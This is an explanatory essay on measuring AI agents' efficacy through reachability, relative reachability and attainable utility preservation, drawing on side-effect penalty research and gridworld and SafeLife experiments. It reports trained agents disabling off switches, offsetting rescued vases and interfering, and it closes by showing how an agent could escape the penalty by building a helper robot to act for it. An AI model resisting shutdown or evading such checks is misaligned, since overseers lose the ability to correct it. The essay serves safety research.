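# Reachability, attainable utility, power and empowerment as measures of an AI agent's efficacy

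## What efficacy means, and what a measure of it would have to do

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a language model with tools, that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Its efficacy is its capacity to perceive and affect its environment. Two agents that run on the same model, know the same things and reach the same opinion about a share still differ greatly in efficacy if one can only recommend the trade to a customer and the other can place the order. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) introduce the idea with a similar pair in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They also compare a medical system that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that administers treatment through connected devices.

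Both kinds of financial agent now exist. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that the American brokerage Robinhood was opening trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer can tell the agent in plain English to buy $200 of Ford stock or to run a strategy overnight, and can cap the size of its trades or require approval before each one. Other firms set different limits. When Robinhood first let customers link their own agents, ChatGPT's finance features could analyse a user's financial data but could not trade (The Decoder, *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*). In a pilot at the brokerage Charles Schwab, traders can connect an AI model to the firm's systems, but the model cannot move money in client accounts (EconoTimes, *Schwab Tests Trader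 AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*, 2026). OpenAI supplies models for both Robinhood's trading agents and ChatGPT's finance features, so the permissions seem to matter here at least as much as the model.

AI safety research and neighbouring fields have several exact quantities that might measure the difference. Researchers count the situations an agent can reach, compare what it could achieve before and after an action, average its prospects over many possible goals, or compute how much information its actions carry about what happens next. They devised most of them for other purposes: to penalise an agent's side effects, to prove theorems about optimal behaviour, or to give a robot something to do when it has no task. Whether any of them also measures efficacy depends on what one takes efficacy to be.

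### Two factors and a matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat efficacy as one of four dimensions along which agents vary, the others being autonomy, goal complexity and generality. On their account, something that cannot influence an environment is not an agent. An agent's efficacy depends on how much control it has over outcomes in its environment and on how much that environment matters for human life and well-being.

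They grade control in four levels. An observation-only agent can observe its environment but not change it. A constrained agent has few actions, or actions with small effects, and those effects are typically local and temporary. An agent with intermediate impact can make substantial, lasting changes to several parts of its environment, sometimes moving it to an equilibrium it would not otherwise have reached. An agent with comprehensive impact can reshape its environment along many dimensions and comes close to controlling it completely.

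For the environments they propose three kinds, which differ in how long changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and what they mean for other people. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries and often a reset button; a board game on a computer is one. In a mediated environment the agent affects the real world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do about it. In a physical environment the agent handles tangible objects with nobody in between, and some of what it does may be impossible to undo. Crossing the two factors gives a matrix with six grades, from E.0 to E.5:

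| Kind of environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Outside the observation-only column, the grade rises by one for each step up in control and for each step from simulated to mediated or from mediated to physical. An agent with a few weak actions in the physical world therefore gets the same grade, E.3, as an agent with near-total command of a simulation. Giving steps in control and environment equal weight is a fairly strong assumption.

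Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scale to four older systems. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets E.1; ChatGPT-3.5, which could only produce text, gets E.2; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3; and a Waymo self-driving car gets E.4. AlphaGo has complete mastery of the game and can bring about nearly any result on the board, but they count it as constrained because it can affect only the outcome of games and cannot alter the rules. So control here means something like the breadth of what an agent can alter, although their own gloss, the level of control over outcomes, would also cover skill. Anyone designing a measure of efficacy will have to decide whether to count skill as well as breadth.

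The trading agent raises a different difficulty because it fits none of the rows. No person interprets its order before the order takes effect, so its environment is not mediated in the sense above. It touches nothing tangible, so its environment is not physical either, and nobody can reset the market afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls in the same gap, since the two researchers describe it as acting mainly through people but also more directly, through requests it sends to other programs. The natural fix is to read the last row as "real and direct" instead of "physical". That would put a trading agent with modest limits at E.3 and leave the version that only recommends trades at E.2, which seems about right, but the paper does not make this change.

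Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic for use before deployment and say that a more precise understanding, including sector-by-sector analysis, has to follow. They add that the weights of the three environments may need to change with the use case, and that speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility might deserve their own dimensions. In a footnote, they suggest that empowerment could measure the control factor. They call efficacy in an environment a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power in the domains that matter to people, and they stress that the same model can have very different efficacy depending on its environment and tools. A grade or number therefore applies to a deployment, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions and surroundings.

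Efficacy is distinct from autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, though the two are easy to confuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. In practice, the two are hard to separate completely. If a Robinhood customer switches on the approval step, the agent loses autonomy. Its efficacy on the matrix also drops, because a person now stands between its order and the market, making its environment a mediated one. How far its efficacy actually drops depends on whether the customer reads the requests or just taps "approve", which the grade does not reflect.

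### Four small deployments

Most of the exact measures apply to a model of the agent's situation called a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a list of states, which are the ways the world can be, and a list of actions, one of which the agent takes at each time step. It also gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the chosen action. These probabilities depend on nothing else, so the description of the present state has to include anything in the past that still matters. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this framework and calls a state terminal if every action taken there leads straight back to it, which means that nothing the agent does there makes any difference.

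Four toy deployments are enough to show how the measures behave, because each isolates one feature that matters for efficacy.

| Deployment | What the agent can do | States of the world | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Open any of eight files; it changes nothing | One | There is nowhere to go |
| Drafter | Set a draft to any of four versions, as often as it likes | Four, each one step from every other | Yes, always |
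| Payer | Keep a sum of money, or transfer it irrevocably | Two: money kept (the start), money transferred | No, the transfer is final |
| Logger | Leave a log blank, or add one permanent, trivial line | Two: log blank (the start), line added | No, the line stays |

In each case the agent can also leave things as they are, and every action succeeds with certainty.

The count for Reader covers only the world and leaves out what the agent knows, because efficacy concerns effects on the environment, and an agent that has read a file and told nobody has not affected anything outside itself. If the model also recorded which files Reader had opened, there would be 256 states, one for each possible set of opened files, and Reader would have the highest count of the four deployments. Leaving out knowledge keeps perception separate from effect, as the matrix does when it grades every observation-only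 agent at E.0. But it also leaves out a risk, since a Reader that has seen a password is less harmless if someone later gives it a tool.

The important pair is Payer and Logger, which are the same MDP apart from the names of their states. Each has two states and a one-way step between them. Any measure that depends only on states, actions and probabilities must therefore give them the same number, however much money is at stake. Drafter has twice as many states as Payer, but its choice of state matters less because it can always choose again.

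### Reward, value and the bit

Several of the measures also need a way to express goals. A reward function does this by attaching a number to each state, which the agent collects at every step the world spends there. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. The value of a policy from a starting state is the expected total:

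V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here R is the reward function, s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the state one step later, and E is the average over any randomness. The optimal value of a state is the largest V that any policy can achieve from it.

In the Payer example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is to have the money transferred, with a reward of 1 for each step at which it is gone and 0 otherwise. The best policy transfers the money immediately and collects 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A policy that never transfers it collects 0. The optimal value at the start is 9 whichever policy the agent follows, because optimal value measures what is possible from a state, not what will happen. If the goal is instead to keep the money, the optimal value at the start is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. After the transfer it is 0, since no policy can bring the money back.

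Other measures use bits, a unit of information. Learning which of n equally likely things happened gives log₂ n bits, so two alternatives give one bit, four give two and eight give three. The average is lower when the alternatives are not equally likely. If one of two outcomes has a 90% chance, learning which one occurred gives about 0.47 bits on average. Learning which file Reader opened can give up to three bits about Reader's behaviour, but none about the state of the world, because the world is the same whichever file Reader opened.

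### Capacity and impact

The measures fall into two families that should not be confused. A capacity measure scores a position by what the agent could bring about from it. Turner and colleagues, for example, understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, an idea they take from philosophy, and they compute it for each state. An impact measure scores an action by how much it changed things compared with a baseline, which is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

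For Payer, capacity and impact differ sharply. The agent has more capacity before the transfer, when it has a real choice, than afterwards, when it has none. Its impact comes from the transfer itself, so an agent that never makes the transfer has capacity throughout but no impact. Impact also depends on the baseline in a way that capacity need not. If a standing order was going to send the same money to the same person a minute later, the agent's transfer changed very little, even though the agent did exactly the same thing.

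Efficacy is a capacity to affect the environment, so it belongs with the capacity measures. Impact measures can be adapted to measure it by taking the largest impact among all the actions open to an agent. The result describes the agent's position, but a measure that scores single actions well might do badly when adapted this way.

### Six tests

The six tests below for a measure of an agent's efficacy are inferences from the definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not list them, though their text supports most of them, and another reader could reasonably drop or add one.

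1. The measure is zero when the agent can change nothing. This is the observation-only column of the matrix. Reader has to score zero, no matter how many files it can open.

2. The measure does not fall when the agent gains a tool. An agent can leave a tool unused, so whatever it could do before, it can still do. There is an honest objection to this: a language model with a very long list of tools may start to pick the wrong ones, and then it gets less done than it did with a short list. It seems best to treat that as a loss of competence and to apply the test with the agent's skill at its old tools held constant. Otherwise this test and the next would contradict each other.

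3. The measure reflects the agent's competence as well as its tools. Give Drafter the goal of having version C in place, with a reward of 1 for each step at which it is, and start it from version A with γ at 0.9. The best policy is worth 9. An agent that picks one of the four versions at random at every step is worth 2.25. Both have the same tools and the same permissions, and it would be strange to credit them with equal control over the draft. Any measure that rests on optimal value, or on any other maximum over everything an agent might do, is in danger here, because it credits the agent with the best conceivable use of its tools.

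4. The measure is higher where the outcomes matter more. Payer should score above Logger. Since the two are identical as MDPs, a measure can pass only if it takes in something from outside the model, such as weights for the importance of outcomes. A measure that fails might still serve for the control factor alone, but then it covers half of the definition.

5. The measure is comparable across deployments. A grade of E.3 is supposed to mean the same for a chatbot as for a robot, and a safety rule with a threshold in it needs this even more. The danger lies in how finely someone describes the world. Suppose one modeller gives Payer two states, while another also records the minute of the day at which the money left, which makes 1,441. The agent is no more powerful under the longer description. If its score goes up all the same, a comparison between two deployments may only reflect the habits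 of the people who modelled them.

6. Someone can estimate the measure from data that exist. An MDP needs a full list of states and a probability for every transition, which is no trouble for a toy and a great deal of trouble for an agent with a web browser. Public information about real agents is thin. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 widely deployed systems, starts from the observation that basic questions still lack clear answers, among them which domains people deploy agents in and how developers evaluate them. A company that runs agents presumably knows much more. Roberts cites a figure of nearly 30 million transactions a day by agents on Robinhood's platform, and a brokerage has to keep records of its trades. Even complete records would leave a gap, though. They show what the agents did, and efficacy also includes everything that they could have done and did not do.

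## Reachability: which situations an agent can bring about

The simplest exact measure of what an agent could do is the number of situations it could bring about. A state is reachable if some policy leads to it from the agent's current state. When outcomes depend on chance, reachability is a matter of degree. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure it by the highest probability of ever reaching the state under any policy.

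That definition treats a state one step away and a state a million steps away alike. A discounted version takes account of the delay:

R(x; y) = max over all policies of E[ γᴺ ]

Here x is the agent's present state, y is the target, and N is the number of steps a policy needs to get from x to y. If the policy never reaches y, γᴺ counts as 0. When γ is 0.9, the agent's present state has a reachability of 1, a target one step away has 0.9, and a target ten steps away has about 0.35. Setting γ to 1 gives the undiscounted version.

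Counting the present state, Reader can reach 1 state, Drafter can reach 4, and Payer and Logger can reach 2 each. The sums of their discounted reachabilities are 1 for Reader, 3.7 for Drafter, and 1.9 each for Payer and Logger. Both measures rank Drafter first, above Payer, which can irrevocably give money away.

Counting reachable states has some merits as a measure of efficacy. If the count excludes the present state, Reader correctly scores zero. A new tool can also never lower the count. But the count assumes the best policy, so a Drafter that picks versions at random scores as well as a skilled one, and Payer and Logger get the same score.

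Counting reachable states also includes changes the agent does not cause. This problem does not show up in the toy deployments because nothing in them changes unless the agent acts. If Reader is in a room with a running clock and the state includes the time, every hour of the day becomes reachable, and Reader's count goes up although Reader still changes nothing. A count of what will or could happen needs a comparison with what would have happened anyway.

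### From a count to a comparison

Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, were not trying to measure efficacy. They wanted to stop a trained agent from causing side effects. An agent whose task is to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, and its designer cannot list every object it should leave alone. Their approach subtracts a general penalty from the reward for the task:

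total reward = task reward − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

The deviation measure d quantifies how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets the weight of that deviation relative to the task.

An obvious choice for d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline, 1 − R(actual; baseline), which they call unreachability. But this reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. This matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that rewarding reversibility then gives the cook no reason to avoid also setting the kitchen on fire.

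Relative reachability looks at every state instead of one. First choose a baseline state, s′. Then compute how reachable each state s is from the baseline and from the actual state, sₜ. Where the actual state is worse off, keep the difference; where it is equal or better off, write 0. Finally, average over all the states in the model, of which there are |S|:

d(sₜ; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

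For Payer, the baseline is "money kept", the actual state is "money transferred", and there is no discounting. Both states are reachable from the baseline, but only "money transferred" is reachable after the transfer. The loss is therefore 1 for "money kept" and 0 for "money transferred", which averages to 1/2. Logger's permanent line also scores 1/2 by the same calculation. Drafter can reach every version of the draft from every other, so no rewriting loses anything and its score is 0, which reverses the order that the count gave.

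With γ at 0.9, Payer and Logger still score 1/2, but changing the draft from A to B now scores 0.025. Version A was the current version and is now one step away, so its reachability falls by 0.1, which is averaged over four states. The discounted measure adds a small penalty when a state takes more steps to reach, even if it remains reachable.

Comparing reachability state by state also detects changes that comparing the number of reachable states would miss. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a room with two vases, which has four states. Breaking one vase scores 1/2. They also compare the state in which only the first vase is broken with the state in which only the second is. Two states are reachable from each, so the counts are equal, but relative reachability gives a score of 1/4 because the first vase can no longer be intact.

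Breaking both vases scores 3/4 by the same formula, so the measure does respond to magnitude, though it levels off quickly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable and scores 1/2, and breaking all hundred scores just under 1. In general, k independent, permanent yes-or-no changes score 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. The score of 1/2 for Payer and Logger is therefore not due to the toy example's small size, because one permanent mark halves the reachable states no matter how many other features the agent can freely change back and forth.

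### What to compare with

The oldest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works well when only the agent changes the environment, but in a conveyor-belt restaurant, the belt and the customers change it too. The belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it, and every state with that dish in it becomes unreachable. An agent penalized for all such losses does best by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

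The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Suppose the belt instead carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks. Once the agent has saved the vase, states with a broken vase take longer to reach than they would from the baseline, so discounting makes them less reachable. The agent therefore receives a small penalty at every step while the vase is safe. It can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties, a behavior called offsetting.

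*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for each action once, when it acts, and undoing the action later does not reduce the penalty. But an agent that puts a vase on the belt gets no penalty at first, because the vase is still intact one step later, and none when the vase breaks, because by then it would break even if the agent did nothing. An inaction rollout fixes this by comparing how the world would develop from each of the two states if the agent stayed idle. Krakovna and colleagues average the reachability of each state along the whole rollout, with weights that shrink by a factor γ per step. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later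 time.

Rollouts can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent harm that its earlier actions set in motion. In the example from the 2020 paper, the agent has to go to the shop, and wind through the open front door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous example. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then keeps rolling, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and braking afterwards does not reverse the penalty.

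Offsetting is bad when it undoes the effect the task was meant to achieve (putting the vase back on the belt) and good when it undoes other effects (closing the door, braking). The choice of baseline cannot separate these cases. Krakovna proposes returning to the plain inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting, by rewarding the agent in every state where the task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent rewarded for as long as the vase is safe has a reason to resist being switched off. They regard offsetting as unsolved.

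Doing nothing can also be dangerous. On a winding road, inaction leads to a crash, so the stepwise baseline does not penalize a driving agent for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues describe the opposite problem in chaotic environments, where almost any action leads far from where inaction would have led. A penalty large enough to affect the agent's behavior then stops it from acting at all.

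### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations on gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and corrects it from experience. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes and not at all in the last 1,000. A performance score hidden from the agent recorded whether it behaved as the designers wanted, scaled so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the specific misbehaviour each board was built to provoke. Results are averages over 20 runs. For discounted relative reachability, keeping only losses, they came out as follows:

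| Board | Misbehaviour | Score without any penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | 0.8 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Puts the rescued vase back | 0.98 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner for good | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability outperforms unreachability on the Box board. The agent has to move a box to reach its goal, and whichever way it pushes, it can't return to the starting state. Unreachability gives every push the maximum penalty, so with all three baselines the agent takes the short route and wedges the box in the corner. Relative reachability penalizes the corner more, since the agent can then no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere, so it takes the longer route. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed the Vase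 board with the inaction baseline, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so there was no penalty to offset.

These results are weaker evidence for the penalty than the row of passes suggests. On Sushi and Vase the agent already behaved well without a penalty, so those two boards show only that the penalty does not make things worse when the baseline is well chosen. Box is the only board where the penalty improved the agent's behavior. The researchers also tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 for each combination and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a designer who does not know what the side effects are would not have.

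On a fourth board, the agent could disable an off switch before the switch ended the episode. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline let the agent do this when it penalized only losses of reachability, because staying switched on makes more states reachable. Penalizing gains as well as losses stopped this. Turner and colleagues found the same problem when they tested relative reachability, again with the inaction baseline, on five boards they chose. The agent avoided wedging a crate, bumping into a pedestrian and blocking a pallet on its way to someone, but it disabled the off switch and put a rescued vase back on its belt. They expect that relative reachability would pass all five boards with a stepwise baseline and gains included, but they did not run that version. Their own measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces reachable states with a set of reward functions.

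The 2020 paper gives the idea a firmer theoretical basis. It proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to complete a randomly drawn future task, but only up to the ability it would have had under the baseline. In a deterministic environment, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and the researchers prove that following the baseline is optimal when the agent has no current task, so the reward gives it no reason to interfere. They compared this with a reversibility reward, given for being able to return to the start. In the tests, the agent collected coins on a small board and could reach them faster by pushing boxes into positions they could not be moved back from. The reversibility reward left two side effects per episode with two boxes and three with three, the same as no extra reward. The future-task reward left none with two boxes. With three boxes, the exact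 computation ran out of memory and a neural network approximation left about one per episode, even though the board was far simpler than a web browser.

### From impact to efficacy

Relative reachability scores what an agent did. To score what it could do, take the largest value over all the plans open to it:

capacity = max over plans of d(state after the plan; state after doing nothing for as long)

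This step extrapolates from the definitions of Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues, who don't take it themselves. The resulting measure has to cover plans rather than single actions, because in the room with two vases one blow scores 1/2 and two blows score 3/4.

| Deployment | Reachable states | The same, discounted | Largest relative reachability | The same, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
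| Reader | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafter | 4 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Payer | 2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logger | 2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Interference and offsetting are bad incentives that arise only if someone trains an agent on the score. A safety team that only reads the score can use the plain inaction baseline without worrying about either. That baseline also solves the problem of the clock. Whatever Reader does, the time of day will be the same as if it had done nothing, so its score is 0 even in a world that changes on its own.

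But counting only losses now looks like a mistake. Suppose a standing order is about to send Payer's money away for good, and the only action the agent can take is to cancel it. Cancelling makes more states reachable than doing nothing would, so it causes no loss and the agent scores 0. An agent that can prevent other people's irreversible acts, or its own shutdown, surely has some efficacy. Counting gains as well gives the agent in the example 1/2, the same score as for making the transfer, which seems right.

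The measure also fails in a less expected way when Payer gets a second tool, one that recalls the money. Each state can then be reached from the other, so Payer's undiscounted score drops from 1/2 to 0, even though the agent can still do everything it could do before. This breaks the requirement that a new tool should never lower the score, and it would happen with ordinary tools such as version control or a refund function. Discounting makes the drop smaller but does not prevent it. If each recall attempt succeeds one time in ten, the discounted score is about 0.26.

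The same arithmetic explains why the measure misses large reversible effects. Suppose Drafter's four versions are four price lists for an online shop. The MDP is unchanged, so the agent still scores 0, although a day on the wrong list could cost the shop a lot of money. The modeller could reasonably include the lost sales in the description of the state, which would make the change irreversible. But then nearly everything would be irreversible, and the score would depend on which consequences the modeller chose to include.

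Trivial permanent changes also add up too quickly. A Logger that can write ten independent permanent lines scores 0.999, about twice Payer's score, however large the payment. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Without some such weighting, largest relative reachability measures how much an agent can make permanent, regardless of its importance.

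It is still useful to know whether an action is permanent, and developers of tool-using agents have started to classify this tool by tool. *POLAR*, a system by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), looks for a sequence of calls that would undo a proposed action and scores each step between 0 and 1, using relations that people wrote by hand. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings it to 0 regardless of what else is at stake, a fault that unreachability shares. Kang and colleagues state that the score measures recoverability, not overall safety. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only a change to the tools, not a better planner, prompt or language model, can remove the lasting effects of an action that has no exact inverse. This fits the toy results, where skill made no difference to any score.

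*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), the widest survey so far, sorts 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. About 62% are in the read-only class, and 21.5% are in the least recoverable class, which includes anything sent to outsiders. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require that a full record of the earlier state exists, that an agent has the authority to write it back, and that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. They also warn that an action may do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so severity has to be judged separately.

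The percentages are draft labels. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have noticed the change and who could reverse it.

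## Attainable utility: how an action changes what an agent could achieve

Relative reachability weights every state equally and measures only whether, or how soon, the agent can reach it. Most goals depend on more than reaching a state. For example, a shop owner wants the right price list in place every day, and a customer wants to have as much money left as possible. Attainable utility therefore replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions. The attainable utility for each function is its optimal value, which is the most reward the agent could still collect if it started pursuing that goal now. An action has a large impact if it changes these values a lot.

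Turner and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Conservative Agency* and called it attainable utility preservation, or AUP. They had in mind a designer who writes the wrong reward function and notices only after the agent has acted. If a factory robot breaks a machine on its way to the wrong place, the designer can correct the reward that sent it there, but this doesn't repair the machine. An agent that stays able to serve many goals probably also stays able to serve the one the designer meant, even without being told what that is. Turner (2022) later described the problem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* as a game in which a person reveals the objective only after the agent has started to act. The agent does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives.

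### The penalty and its arithmetic

Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for a reward function R:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · E[ optimal value of the next state ]

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one, and names one action, ∅, as doing nothing. The penalty adds up, over the auxiliary set, how far acting departs from not acting, and a scale term turns the sum into a proportion:

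penalty(s, a) = Σ | Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) |

scale(s) = Σ Q(s, ∅)

training reward = task reward − λ · penalty / scale

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts against the task. For the four toy deployments, take γ = 0.9 and one auxiliary reward per state, worth 1 at each step in that state and 0 elsewhere. Here is the sum for Payer's transfer:

| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Transfer | Difference |
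|---|---|---|---|
| Money kept | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 9 |
| Money transferred | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 18.1 | | 9.9 |

The score is 9.9/18.1, or about 0.55. For Drafter, which starts at version A and changes the draft to B, the sum runs over four rewards:

| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Change to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 | 0.9 |
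| Version B | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 |
| Version C | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Version D | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 34.3 | | 1.8 |

That comes to 1.8/34.3, or about 0.05. Reader scores 0, since opening a file leaves its single value at 10. Logger's line has the same table as Payer's transfer, only with different labels, so it also scores 0.55.

The gap between Payer and Drafter depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0.996, which Turner and colleagues used, Payer scores 0.50 and Drafter 0.002. Drafter scores so low because the agent can undo the change in one step, and a one-step delay barely reduces attainable utility when γ is close to 1.

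The scale term corrects for the units of reward but not for its zero point. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 1,000 does not change the ratio. Adding 1 to every reward raises each value by 10, and Payer's score drops to 9.9/38.1, or 0.26, although the goals are the same. Turner and colleagues also offer a version that divides by the penalty of some mild action, which avoids this problem. But someone has to pick that action for each deployment, and Payer has no mild action available.

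### Why gains count

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable, as well as less capable, to discourage it from resisting shutdown. If only losses counted, as with relative reachability, the agent could disable its off switch without penalty, and the designers might never get to install the corrected reward function. Using the absolute difference heavily penalises an agent for resisting shutdown, and also for switching itself off when nobody was going to.

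A measure of efficacy should count gains as well as losses, as in the case of the cancelled standing order, but a single sum doesn't separate the two. Of Payer's 9.9, 9 is a loss (nobody can achieve the goal of keeping the money any more) and 0.9 is a gain (the money has gone one step sooner). A tool that deletes backups and a tool that gives the agent new passwords could get the same total, but they need quite different safeguards. Someone who only wants to read the measure would do better to total gains and losses separately.

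### Five small boards

Turner and colleagues tried AUP on the five gridworlds on which relative reachability had disabled the off switch and put the rescued vase back. A hidden score gave 1 for completing the task and took away 2 for the side effect. The auxiliary set held 30 reward functions, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned their optimal values over 6,000 episodes, 4,000 of them spent exploring at random. The full version then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board. The variants each changed a design choice:

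| Version | Boards it failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP | None |
| No penalty | Crate, pedestrian, off switch |
| Losses only | Off switch |
| Starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Inaction baseline from the beginning | Vase |
| No model, comparison over one step | Off switch |

The version without a model failed because the agent could still disable the switch after one idle step, so acting now and waiting had nearly the same value. In the worked example, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount rate used. Longer rollouts restored the difference in value between acting and waiting.

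More surprisingly, none of the auxiliary rewards described crates or pedestrians, yet five random ones were enough on the crate board. If the values of different goals were unrelated, finding one that resembles "don't wedge the crate" should take an enormous number of random draws. Turner and colleagues conclude that the values are correlated. For example, spilling paint sets back every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and hiking for an hour delays every goal that requires getting to the airport.

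The method was sensitive to its settings. With a low γ, the agent incurred large penalties just for moving, because the auxiliary values then depended mostly on its immediate surroundings. With λ above 1, it never finished a task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and brought every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and finishing gave a negative reward of 1 − λ.

### SafeLife

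Each of those boards had a few dozen states and one side effect to avoid. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. They judged that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change on their own.

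*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP there with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. A second network learned the optimal values for that reward over a million steps, and then the agent trained on its task with the penalty. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells, which the task reward ignored, ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The paper compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task alone.

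| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 27.8% | Above PPO's |
| Remove cells, easy | About 75% | About equal |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Below PPO's |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

A cruder penalty on every departure from the starting state caused fewer side effects on the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. On the fourth, the agent usually earned none. AUP seems to do better there because it gives only a small penalty for moving a crate and putting it back. The researchers prove a bound that explains this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can get from either of two states to the other with certainty within k steps, the states' optimal values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, this bound is 1 for a one-step change and about 6.5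 for a ten-step change, compared with a maximum of 10 for an irreversible one.

The SafeLife results are hard to interpret as evidence about the measure, though. Turner and colleagues tuned the settings on the first task and tested agents on the same levels used for training. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, the reverse of the gridworld result, and they could not explain why. They suspected that the penalty might also be helping the agent learn its task, which would account for the higher rewards. The penalty also relied on whatever values the network had learned, and such a penalty can reduce side effects even if those values are poor estimates of what the agent could achieve.

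### Helpers, and the meaning of doing nothing

An agent can largely avoid AUP's penalty by building another agent to do its task. Suppose an agent builds a robot and programs it to stand still for two turns and then pursue the task by any means. During construction, the first agent can still serve each auxiliary goal about as well as before, so the penalty is small. Once the robot is running, the first agent does nothing. The formula then compares inaction with inaction, so the penalty is zero from then on, whatever the robot does.

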